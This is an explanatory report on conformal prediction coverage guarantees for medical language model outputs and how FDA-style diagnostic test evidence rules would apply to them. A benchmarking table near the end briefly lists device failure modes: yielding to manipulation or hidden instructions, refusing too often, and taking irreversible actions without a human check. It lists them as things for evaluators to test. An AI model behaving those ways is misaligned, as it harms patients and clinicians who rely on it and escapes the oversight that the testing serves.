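# What regulators would need before accepting coverage guarantees from language model outputs

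## What a coverage guarantee is

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, called a prediction set. It comes with a proof about its coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. The user picks a target coverage in advance, commonly 90% or 95%. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025). The field was small until recently. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues counted 16 computer science preprints that used the phrase in 2018 and 224 in 2023 (*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*).

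Medical researchers tried conformal prediction fairly early. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, searched the literature in April 2021 and found 14 clinical papers. One team had tried to sort 6,387 hospital patients with severe abdominal pain among nine possible conditions. Most of the teams had worked without practising clinicians, and none had used a language model.

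Language models have since made the problem more pressing, because they answer medical questions fluently whether or not the answer is right. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of a man who developed bromism, or bromide poisoning, after consulting a language model about diet. A medical device regulator might accept a coverage guarantee as evidence of safety, but whether it should depends on what the proof establishes.

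### One question, five options

Here is an invented question in the style of a medical licensing exam. A 34-year-old woman has sharp chest pain and shortness of breath two days after a long flight. Which diagnosis is most likely: pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), collapsed lung, pneumonia, pericarditis or a strained muscle?

A language model can assign a probability to each option. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical language models, prompts the model to reply with a single token for its chosen option. The study then takes the logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes probabilities, for that option and the others. For closed GPT models, it uses the log-probabilities available through the company's programming interface. Suppose the five probabilities for the chest pain question are 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, in the order above.

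An ordinary system would return only "pulmonary embolism". The 0.55 is little help to a doctor, since nobody has shown that answers given that number are right 55% of the time. A prediction set would instead read "pulmonary embolism or collapsed lung", and it counts as correct if it contains the right diagnosis. Conformal prediction is a rule for deciding how far down the list the set should go.

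### Finding the cut-off

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method starts with a trained model and a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases not used in training. For example, the developer might have 999 exam questions with an answer key. The developer also chooses a miss rate, written α (alpha), which is the share of cases in which the prediction set may lack the correct answer. In this example α is 0.10, so the target coverage is 90%.

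The developer runs the model on all 999 questions and gives each one a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the correct answer fits the model's output. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The score is 0.03 if that probability was 0.97, and 0.92 if it was only 0.08.

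Next the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 1000 \times 0.90 \rceil = 900,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration questions and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.85. That is the cut-off. On at least 900 of the 999 calibration questions, then, the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.15 or more.

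The correct answer to a new question is unknown, so the developer's software scores each option as if it were correct and keeps those that score 0.85 or less. An option therefore needs a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set.

| Option | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Collapsed lung | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Pneumonia | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
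| Pericarditis | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
| Strained muscle | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |

The same cut-off applies to every later question, but the size of the set varies with the probabilities. If the model gives one option a probability of 0.96, the set contains only that option. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.24, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.10, the set contains the first four options. The set can even be empty. With a much stronger model, the cut-off might fall to 0.30, which admits only options with a probability of 0.70 or more, and no option in the chest pain question would qualify.

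*Knowing When to Abstain* also uses a cumulative score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to and including the correct one. If collapsed lung had been the right diagnosis, that score would be 0.55 plus 0.25, or 0.80. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simpler score gives the smallest sets on average, but those sets tend to miss the correct answer too often on hard groups of cases. The cumulative score is meant to correct this.

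### Why the guarantee holds

Write $X$ for the new question, $Y$ for its correct answer and $C(X)$ for the prediction set. The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 999 calibration questions and α at 0.10, coverage is at least 90% and, provided no two scores tie, at most 90.1%. The lower bound is the one that matters for safety.

The proof uses ranks. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the cut-off. Adding this score to the 999 calibration scores makes 1,000. If the new question is no different in kind from the calibration questions, its correct answer's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The score is at or below the cut-off when it is among the lowest 900, which has a probability of 900 in 1,000. Ties can only raise this probability.

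The argument also explains the $n+1$ in the rank formula, since the new question counts as one of the thousand. If the calibration set is very small, the required rank may not exist. With eight questions and α = 0.10, for example, the cut-off would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores. By convention the cut-off is then infinite, so the guarantee still holds, but only because the set includes every option, which makes it useless as an answer.

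The condition that the new question is "no different in kind" is the one assumption, and its name is exchangeability. Let $Z_i$ stand for the $i$-th question together with its answer. The sequence is exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$,

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n+1)}),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". In plain words, somebody could shuffle the calibration cases and the new case together without changing the probabilities of anything. This asks for less than independence. A thousand questions drawn at random from a fixed exam bank, without putting any back, are exchangeable even though each draw changes what is left for the next.

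The assumption is easy to break. If the developer calibrates on exam questions and doctors type in notes about patients on a ward, there is no reason to expect the new score to be equally likely to take every rank, and the proof no longer applies. The 999 calibration scores would look the same either way. Bellotti and Zhao add the condition that the software contains no coding errors. For both reasons, they want developers to test coverage on real data rather than rely on the theorem alone.

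The probability in the formula is also an average over new cases and random draws of the calibration set, which is why statisticians call it marginal coverage. Strictly, a 95% guarantee describes how the procedure performs over many patients. Campos and colleagues note that the probability is not conditional on any particular input. Bellotti and Zhao write more loosely that a patient, John Smith, whose prediction set at the 95% level is {B, D}, has disease B or D "with 95% probability".

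### Why it attracts people who want safety claims

The argument about ranks holds even for a bad model, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a bad model produces larger sets. If the scores were pure noise, each option would have about a 90% chance of entering the set, so the average set for a five-option question would hold about four and a half options. If a model gave 0.20 to every option of every question, all its scores would be 0.80 and every set would contain all five options, giving 100% coverage but no useful information.

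Real failures are less extreme but work the same way. If the model gave the correct answer a tiny probability more often, the 900th smallest score might be 0.98 instead of 0.85, and the set for the chest pain question would contain all five diagnoses. Coverage figures therefore don't measure whether a system is helpful. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme case from open text, where sets of possible next tokens contain hundreds or thousands of entries and are "technically valid but practically useless".

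The developer also does not need to know the distribution of the data, such as how hard the questions are or which diseases are common. The formula does not require a large calibration set either, although Kladny and colleagues warn that relying on it with a small one can create "an unjustified sense of safety".

This combination appeals to anyone who has to vouch for a system without being able to inspect it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention all require safety before deployment, but none of them puts a number on acceptable risk or gives a method for checking it. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. Levy and Perl propose a different statistical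 technique from conformal prediction, one that estimates how often small random changes to an input cause an error. A public authority decides what failure rate is tolerable and for which inputs, and a statistical test then establishes whether the system meets it. This division of labour would suit conformal prediction too.

Under that scheme, the authority would set α. An auditor could examine the calibration set, and the company would have to supply its model's probabilities but not open up the model itself. Medical guidance already points in this direction. Kladny and colleagues cite FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, which recommends calibrated uncertainty outputs. Bellotti and Zhao call conformal prediction a valuable tool for demonstrating reliability to regulators, but they give the idea only a few sentences and do not compare it with what any regulator asks for.

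### What a device regulator decides

A medical device regulator decides whether a company may sell a particular product for a particular purpose, called the intended use, not whether a model is accurate in general. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) calls this the "intended purpose" and takes it from the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The US rule, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, depends on "objective intent". Advertising, spoken statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution can all show that intent, so a company cannot avoid oversight simply by keeping its label vague. But knowing that doctors use an approved device for something else does not by itself make that use an intended one.

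A coverage of 90% means little to a regulator until somebody specifies whose questions it applies to and who will read the sets. The claims "answers medical questions" and "lists possible causes of chest pain for emergency physicians" therefore need different evidence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires more evidence before sale for riskier medical devices. Its *Overview of Device Regulation* sets out three classes. The agency exempts most devices in the lowest class from review before sale. For most devices in the middle class, the manufacturer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, a route known as 510(k). Devices in the highest class need premarket approval, which includes clinical data to support the claims made for them. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes another route, De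 Novo, for products of low to moderate risk with no predecessor.

In the EU, a manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation of a device's safety and performance in its intended use. The regulation (available on EUR-Lex) also prohibits labels and advertising that may mislead users about a device's performance or leave out a likely risk. A "95% guaranteed" label could arguably violate this rule if doctors took it as a promise about an individual patient.

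Oversight continues once the product is on sale. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, along with certain malfunctions. EU law goes further and requires post-market surveillance, a systematic effort to collect experience with the device and correct what goes wrong. According to the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), review before sale and control afterwards were meant to work together from the start of US device regulation in 1976. A discussion paper from the FDA (2026) covers both for devices built on generative AI.

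*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) sketches what a checkable claim about an AI system might contain. Such a claim would identify one fixed configuration, including the model version, prompts and tools, and declare the mix of situations in which the system will be used. It would also state a failure threshold, statistical levels for certification and for monitoring, a time horizon, a fallback and a class of permitted policies. Conformal prediction offers a candidate for the failure threshold and a way of reasoning about it, but does not specify the rest. Its theorem would remain true even if a developer calibrated on exam questions, sold the system to hospitals and replaced the model a month later. A regulator would therefore need more than the theorem to have a claim it can check and enforce.

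## How regulators accept accuracy claims for diagnostic tests

Diagnostic tests are sometimes wrong, so regulators have long had to decide what evidence of accuracy to accept from manufacturers. Their practice is a useful standard for judging coverage claims. In the US, the FDA gives general, non-binding advice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which covers tests with two possible results, positive and negative.

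### Two error rates

The FDA asks for a test's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition who test negative. In the agency's worked example, 220 people take a new test. Of the 51 who have the condition, 44 test positive, so sensitivity is 44/51, or 86.3%. Of the 169 who don't, 168 test negative, so specificity is 168/169, or 99.4%.

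If the manufacturer reported only that the test was right for 212 of 220 people, or 96.4%, readers would not see that it missed about one in seven people with the condition. The figure also depends on the share of participants who had the condition. If half had, the same test would have been right about 93% of the time. Sensitivity alone can mislead too, because a worthless test that called everybody positive would score 100%. The FDA therefore recommends presenting sensitivity and specificity together.

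Coverage has the same two weaknesses. Marginal coverage can hide a high miss rate for one diagnosis, just as the 96.4% hides the missed patients. Larger sets also raise coverage, much as extra positive results raise sensitivity. A regulator used to diagnostic tests would also want to see the size of the sets and the coverage for each important diagnosis.

Both of the FDA's figures are estimates from one group of people, so the agency asks for a 95% confidence interval around each, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. The interval for sensitivity, based on only 51 sick people, runs from 74.3% to 93.2%, and the interval for specificity runs from 96.7% to 99.9%. Confidence intervals are easy to confuse with prediction sets, but they show uncertainty about a rate rather than about the answer to one question. A developer who claims 95%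 coverage would have to supply a confidence interval for that 95% figure.

### The right answer and the right patients

Someone has to determine who has the condition before anyone can calculate these rates. They do this using a reference standard, which the FDA describes as the "best available method" for establishing whether the condition is present. It can combine several tests with later follow-up of the patient. If no reference standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one. The panel should do this independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects specimens.

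If even that is impossible, the manufacturer can compare the new test with an older one. The FDA then wants the manufacturer to report "percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", since two tests can agree and both be wrong. It also warns against the common shortcut of re-examining only the cases where the two tests disagree and then correcting the results table. These corrections can only make the new test look better, and cases where both tests were wrong still count as successes. Developers would make the same mistake if they asked doctors to review an answer key only where the model had disagreed with it.

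Study participants should represent the test's intended use population. A study that recruits only very healthy and very sick people leaves out the patients who are hardest to diagnose, so it overstates the test's accuracy. Statisticians call this spectrum bias. A calibration set made up of textbook cases would have the same bias.

Verification bias arises when researchers apply the reference standard to some participants and not others. Suppose 100 people have a disease and a test detects 80 of them. If researchers confirm every positive result with a biopsy but only one in ten negative results, they will find the 80 detected cases and about two of the 20 missed ones. Sensitivity calculated from only those cases would be about 98% instead of 80%. A hospital that checked a language model's answers mainly when a doctor was already suspicious would also get a distorted coverage figure, though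 probably one that was too low.

Some tests also produce unclear results, and dropping them usually biases the estimates. The FDA offers the option of calculating the estimates twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. The equivalent for a language model is abstention, when the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. If a system abstains on 20% of questions and reaches 95% coverage on the rest, it has given a set containing the correct answer for only 76% of all questions. Counting every abstention as a success would give 96%. A regulator would need the abstention rate to know which figure was closer to what patients experience.

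The FDA points out that a larger study does not reduce any of these biases. The agency recommends testing the final version of the device, under its final instructions, with several users who have different levels of experience. It also wants results by clinical site and relevant subgroup, and an account of everyone who entered the study. Many of its definitions come from STARD, an international checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. STARD-AI, an extension for tests that use artificial intelligence, was published in 2025. These documents contain no pass mark, so a study can comply with a reporting checklist and still show that a test performs badly. Pass marks are found in the rules for particular devices.

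### Glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor worn on the body that estimates blood sugar every few minutes. Some send their readings straight to an insulin pump. In 2018 the FDA approved Dexcom's De Novo request for its G6 monitor. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets out the conditions for this type of device, which are in US regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355.

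The manufacturer must run a clinical study that compares the monitor with a laboratory measurement of blood taken at the same time. For adults, a set share of readings must fall within a given margin of the laboratory value:

| Monitor's reading (mg/dL) | Margin around the laboratory value | Share within the margin must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | 70% |
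| Above 180 | 15% | 80% |
| Below 70 | 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 | 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 | 40% | 99% |
| Any | 20% | 87% |

The shares in the last column apply to the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so a monitor does not pass if exactly 87% of its study readings fall within the 20% margin. If 88.5% of 1,000 independent readings fall within that margin, the lower bound is about 86.8% and the monitor fails. With the same share of 4,000 readings, the bound rises to about 87.7% and the monitor passes. In practice, many readings come from the same wearer, so they are not independent, and the analysis has to allow for that.

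This FDA rule is the closest existing rule to a coverage guarantee. It requires statistical confidence that at least 87% of a monitor's readings fall within 20% of the laboratory value. The FDA fixed that margin, whereas a conformal method adjusts the size of its sets until they reach the target coverage. A poor language model can therefore reach its target by returning larger sets, but a poor monitor can't pass by giving less precise readings.

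The rule also groups readings by the value the monitor displays, whereas sensitivity and specificity group patients by their true condition. Grouping by displayed value makes sense for safety because the wearer or the pump acts on that value. The corresponding check on a language model would measure coverage among sets that contain a single answer, since doctors are most likely to act on those without further thought. A system with 95% coverage overall could have 93% coverage for single-answer sets and 98% for larger ones.

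The FDA allowed no exceptions in the study for the worst errors. When the monitor reads above 180 mg/dL, no laboratory value may be below 70. A person who sees a high reading may take insulin, which lowers blood sugar and could be fatal if their blood sugar is already low. Likewise, when the monitor reads below 70, no laboratory value may be above 180. The FDA also set a limit on errors in the direction of change: no more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, or the reverse.

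The order lists the harms the FDA considered, starting with wrong treatment decisions after false readings, but doesn't explain how the agency got from those harms to 85% or 70%. Since the FDA wrote the rule while deciding on a particular product, the thresholds presumably also reflect what a good monitor could achieve in 2018. The lowest requirement, 70%, applies to the middle range, where a moderate error is less likely to lead to a dangerous decision. The 15% margin in that range is also harder to meet than the margin for low readings, since it is only 12 mg/dL when blood sugar is 80.

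Besides accuracy, the manufacturer must show that the sensor performs consistently for as long as it is worn and in the presence of common medicines and foods that might interfere with it. The manufacturer must also provide data on children or justify leaving them out, and show in a usability study that the intended users get the expected accuracy. The label must report accuracy separately for five ranges of blood glucose.

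### Reference intervals

Most blood test reports show a "normal range" next to each result. Laboratories call it a reference interval, and it usually contains the central 95% of values found in healthy people. To establish one, a laboratory or manufacturer recruits healthy people who meet stated criteria, measures them and sorts the results. EP28, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, is a common guide to the method.

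The simplest version uses ranks. With 119 healthy people, the interval could run from the third lowest value to the third highest. The 119 values divide the scale into 120 gaps, and the value for another healthy person from the same population is equally likely to fall into any of them. The interval covers 114 of these gaps, so it has a 95% chance of containing that person's value. Split conformal prediction relies on the same argument, with calibration questions in place of healthy people. Doctors have therefore long relied on something very like marginal coverage.

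A reference interval depends on the patient coming from the same population as the people used to set it, just as the coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability. On average, men have more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, than women. A single interval for both sexes would flag too many healthy women as low and miss some anaemic men, even if it contained 95% of all healthy adults. Laboratories therefore use separate intervals where sex or age makes a significant difference.

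Before a laboratory reports any patient's result from a newly introduced FDA-cleared test, US federal rules (eCFR, *Analytic Systems*) require it to show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and precision. It must also check that the manufacturer's reference intervals suit its own patient population. LabCE, a training provider for laboratory staff, notes that the laboratory's director decides how many specimens that check needs. A laboratory that modifies the test has to establish the performance figures itself. Simple tests that the government has exempted, known as waived tests, fall outside these requirements.

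A small check of this kind usually detects an interval that is badly wrong for the local population, but it often misses a modest shortfall. Suppose a laboratory measures 20 healthy local people and accepts the interval if no more than two of them fall outside it. An interval that contains 95% of the local population passes about 92% of the time, but one that contains 90% still passes about 68% of the time, and one that contains 80% about 21%. A hospital that tested a language model on 20 of its own cases would have the same limitation.

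After a test enters use, the eCFR rules require the laboratory to run control samples on each day of testing and process them in the same way as patients' specimens. The laboratory must also verify the calibration at least every six months, after major maintenance, when the controls show an unusual trend and, in most cases, after a complete change of reagents. If it uses calibration material as a control, that material must come from a different production lot from the one used to set the cut-off. Conformal prediction needs the same separation, because a developer would learn almost nothing from measuring coverage on the calibration set.

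The reference range for a test covers 95% of healthy people by convention, not because anyone derived that figure from the harm of an error. By design, one healthy person in 20 gets an abnormal result, and a healthy person who takes 20 unrelated tests has a 64% chance of at least one. Doctors can accept this because they treat a result slightly outside the range as a reason to look further. Laboratories handle dangerous results separately, and their procedure manuals must include, where applicable, the values that signal an immediate threat to life.

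### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Doctors express this as a percentage called saturation. To test an oximeter, researchers lower the oxygen level of healthy volunteers in a laboratory and compare its readings with measurements of arterial blood. The usual summary is the accuracy root mean square, or A<sub>rms</sub>, which combines two kinds of error. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* gives the formula

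$$A_{rms}=\sqrt{M^2+SD^2},$$

where $M$ is the mean difference between the reading and the true value, and $SD$ is the standard deviation of that difference, a measure of how much it varies.

In a 2023 discussion paper, the FDA put the typical A<sub>rms</sub> of recently cleared oximeters at 2 to 3%, and explained that about 95% of readings in testing were therefore within 4 to 6 percentage points of the blood measurement. This is close to a coverage statement, averaged over everyone in the test. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's 2013 guidance recommended at least ten participants, including at least two with darkly pigmented skin.

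An average over such a group is a poor measure of accuracy for the two people with darker skin. Suppose the A<sub>rms</sub> is 2.0% for the eight people with lighter skin and 3.5% for the two with darker skin. The combined figure is 2.4%, so the oximeter would meet a 3% limit despite exceeding it for the second group. The FDA had identified the relevant group years before the controversy, but two people are far too few to estimate the oximeter's accuracy for that group.

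*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study of hospital patients whose oximeters showed a fairly reassuring oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%. Blood tests showed that the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients. A doctor relying on the oximeter might have sent these low-oxygen patients home.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* examined the five fingertip models that NHS England supplied to COVID patients for use at home. All five gave higher readings for darker skin at the same true saturation. This difference barely affected A<sub>rms</sub>, which depended mainly on the scatter of the readings. But the oximeters missed low oxygen much more often in patients with darker skin. They also gave those patients fewer false alarms, so a figure that pooled both kinds of error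 would have hidden part of the problem.

Near a decision threshold, a small shift in an oximeter's average error can nearly double the number of missed cases with little change in A<sub>rms</sub>. Suppose patients have a true saturation of 90% and a nurse acts on any reading below 92%. If the oximeter's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points, about 16% of readings will falsely reassure the nurse. If the oximeter instead reads one point too high on average, that share rises to 31%, while A<sub>rms</sub> rises only from 2.0 to 2.2.

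The FDA issued a safety warning about pulse oximeters in 2021 and consulted outside experts in 2022 and 2024, according to its *Pulse Oximeters* page. In January 2025 it published draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Under the draft, manufacturers would test at least 150 healthy people and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings. Researchers would sort participants into three groups by skin tone, with at least a quarter in each. Nobody who had helped calibrate the oximeter could take part, and the analysis would include every participant and every pair of readings, even invalid or missing ones.

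The draft keeps an overall limit, an A<sub>rms</sub> below 3%, and adds limits on the difference in mean error between any two skin-tone groups. That difference must be below 3.5 points when true saturation is between 70% and 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is above 85%. A second test applies the same limits using skin colour measured by an instrument. The manufacturer has to meet all the limits with statistical confidence, so a point estimate within them is not enough.

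These limits would be a clear improvement, but they apply to average error, not missed cases. The one-point difference in the calculation above would fall within them, although it nearly doubles the share of falsely reassuring readings. The FDA's advisers said in 2022 that other factors, such as poor blood flow, explained some of the difference between patients, but the laboratory studies use healthy volunteers and would show little of that.

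The draft is not yet in force, so the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) remains the current guidance. More than 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, and two industry groups objected that it departed from the international standard for oximeters. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the subject only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that a final version was among the agency's second-tier goals for fiscal 2027, which it pursues if resources permit.

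### What this would require of a coverage claim

All three cases start from a defined population, though the oximeter tests define it least well. A developer would have to say whose questions the coverage figure applies to, and draw both the calibration set and a separate test set from those questions. For the chest pain system, that might mean notes typed by emergency physicians about consecutive patients, including those with unclear symptoms or several illnesses.

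The developer would also have to replace the target coverage with a measured lower bound. The theorem describes the procedure's average coverage, but the glucose rule applies to the finished product. An equivalent rule for language models would require a study of one fixed system in which the lower confidence bound on coverage exceeded a threshold set in advance. If the threshold were 90%, a system calibrated to exactly 90% would usually fail, so developers would have to aim higher.

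Subgroup requirements are harder to carry over to prediction sets, because coverage can fall short for one type of patient, diagnosis or output, such as single-answer sets. The oximeter case suggests that a regulator should name the important groups beforehand and require enough cases in each. Every added group raises the cost of the study. If one in 50 patients with chest pain has pulmonary embolism, a study needs 5,000 consecutive chest pain patients to include about 100 with the condition.

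Under local verification, each hospital would have to check the model on its own patients before using it, and again after an update to the model or the prompt. Laboratories already work this way, and the idea transfers well to language models, but the checks would take much more work. A laboratory can measure 20 healthy volunteers in a morning, whereas a hospital would need doctors to establish the correct answer to each question, sometimes after weeks of follow-up.

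Only the glucose rule clearly ties its threshold to the harm of an error, though part of the reasoning is hidden. Most conformal prediction studies choose 90% or 95% by custom, as laboratories do. A regulator could copy the structure of the glucose rule. It might require the prediction set to contain the exact diagnosis in at least 90% of cases, and some diagnosis that calls for the right emergency treatment in at least 99%. It might also allow no case in the study where the set contained only "strained muscle" but the patient had a clot in the lung. Given the glucose rule, an α of 0.05 that treats these errors alike would be hard to defend.

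### Free-text answers

This comparison works best when the system chooses from a fixed list. A multiple-choice question has one correct option, just as a blood sample has one glucose level, and software can check whether the prediction set contains it. The comparison fits less well when people ask open questions and get paragraphs back, which is how most people use language models.

The reference standard is the first part of diagnostic test evaluation that doesn't carry over easily to language models. Two correct answers to "what could be causing this pain?" may share hardly any words, and a third may be right about the diagnosis and wrong about the dose, so somebody has to judge each one. A panel of doctors applying criteria written in advance would fit the FDA's advice on constructing a reference standard. If a second language model does the grading, the result should probably be called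 "percent agreement", unless the developer has first shown that the grader matches such a panel. The FDA also considers it invalid to let the test under study influence the benchmark, which is a real risk when the grader has seen the first model's answer or shares its training.

Text has no natural margin of error. An error of 15 mg/dL means roughly the same thing on any glucose monitor, but in text a one-character error, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose, may kill the patient, while rewording the whole answer may leave its meaning unchanged. It is also unclear what to count as one result, because a monitor gives one number at a time and a paragraph may contain ten claims. If each claim were correct 95% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 60% of such paragraphs would be free of error.

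Finally, the glucose ranges in the FDA's table cover every reading a monitor can display, but no list of topics covers everything people might ask a chatbot. People can also phrase the same question in endless ways, so a manufacturer can't name every stratum, let alone test them all. Regulators would normally respond by narrowing the intended use until a study could represent it. That would remove much of the appeal of a general-purpose system, and the existing rules for tests offer no obvious alternative. The FDA intends to draft advice on generative AI, which Taylor lists among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

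## What regulators have said about language model devices

No medical device regulator appears to have said it would accept conformal prediction, or the coverage of prediction sets, as evidence. The FDA has come closest, in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, published on 18 August 2026. Part of the paper covers how these devices should express uncertainty and when they should hand a case to a clinician.

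*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding, and the FDA's web page for it describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the agency proposes no policy changes, sets no expectations about the evidence companies must submit and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client note from the law firm Covington. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products, and Covington thinks the same could happen with generative AI.

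The most detailed summary is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions and had campaigned for one of the ideas in the FDA's paper, so its opinions call for more caution than its descriptions.

### The risk grid

The FDA suggests judging each function of a device on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four levels. At the lowest level, the software gives information without directing an action, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack. At the second, it gives information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts alone.

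The second scale measures the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics reports that advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy scores low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care scores high. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

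The chest pain system described earlier would score high for harm. Its place on the first scale, directiveness, is less obvious. The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum and looks at substance over labels, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less of an instruction. A prediction set that contains only "pulmonary embolism" reads much more like a recommendation than one that gives the doctor four diagnoses to choose from, so the same device's place on the scale could change from patient to patient.

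The FDA is also considering whether the same output carries more risk when it is read by a patient, who may be unable to check it, or by a generalist instead of a specialist.

For tools that tell people when to seek care, the FDA would count both failures to send people who need care and referrals of people who don't. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms of sending too many people as unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust. Raising coverage can increase these harms. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain, 20 of whom have an embolism, use a tool that sends them to hospital whenever its set of possible diagnoses includes embolism. Larger sets might catch 19 of the embolisms instead of 18, but send 400 people without one to hospital instead of 200. Coverage would improve, but the FDA might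 well consider the device worse.

The grid does not specify a required level of coverage. The law firm WSGR notes that, by design, it also does not determine whether software is a device, its risk class or the evidence it needs. Covington adds that the FDA describes several test methods but does not say how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring.

### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA compares testing a device with open-ended inputs to examining a doctor, since neither can be tested on every case they might meet. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency cites two recent studies describing generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for the present device rules. Both recommend something closer to medical training and licensing. The FDA borrows this idea at a high level in what it calls a competency-based approach. A device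 would first undergo benchmarking, meaning standard tests outside the clinic, and then clinical confirmation.

Companies would test the device as they intend to deploy it, because prompts, search tools and safety filters change how the underlying model behaves. This suits conformal prediction, whose cut-off is calibrated for one configuration.

Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the FDA and the company would choose according to the device's use and risk:

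| Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | Slow escalation as a case develops, too much reassurance, too many or too few referrals |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Yielding to manipulation or hidden instructions, drifting off task, refusing too often |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
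| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Errors about current guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
| E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Incomplete lists of possible diagnoses, missing follow-up questions, settling too early |
| E.3 Calculation and measurement | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function, unit errors, implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Language that is hard to follow, cold or coercive, or that invites blind trust |
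| R.1 Robustness | Different answers after a repeat, a paraphrase or a change in the order of inputs |
| R.2 Subgroups | Worse results by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
| A.1 Acting through several steps | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible actions without a human check |

Apart from S.3, the element closest to coverage is E.2. A doctor's list of possible diagnoses is a kind of prediction set, and one way to test its completeness is to count how often it contains the right one. R.1 would reveal when a set changes with the patient's wording, which average coverage can hide. Coverage over many patients could still be 95% even if a set includes embolism when the patient writes "short of breath" but drops it when they write "can't catch my breath".

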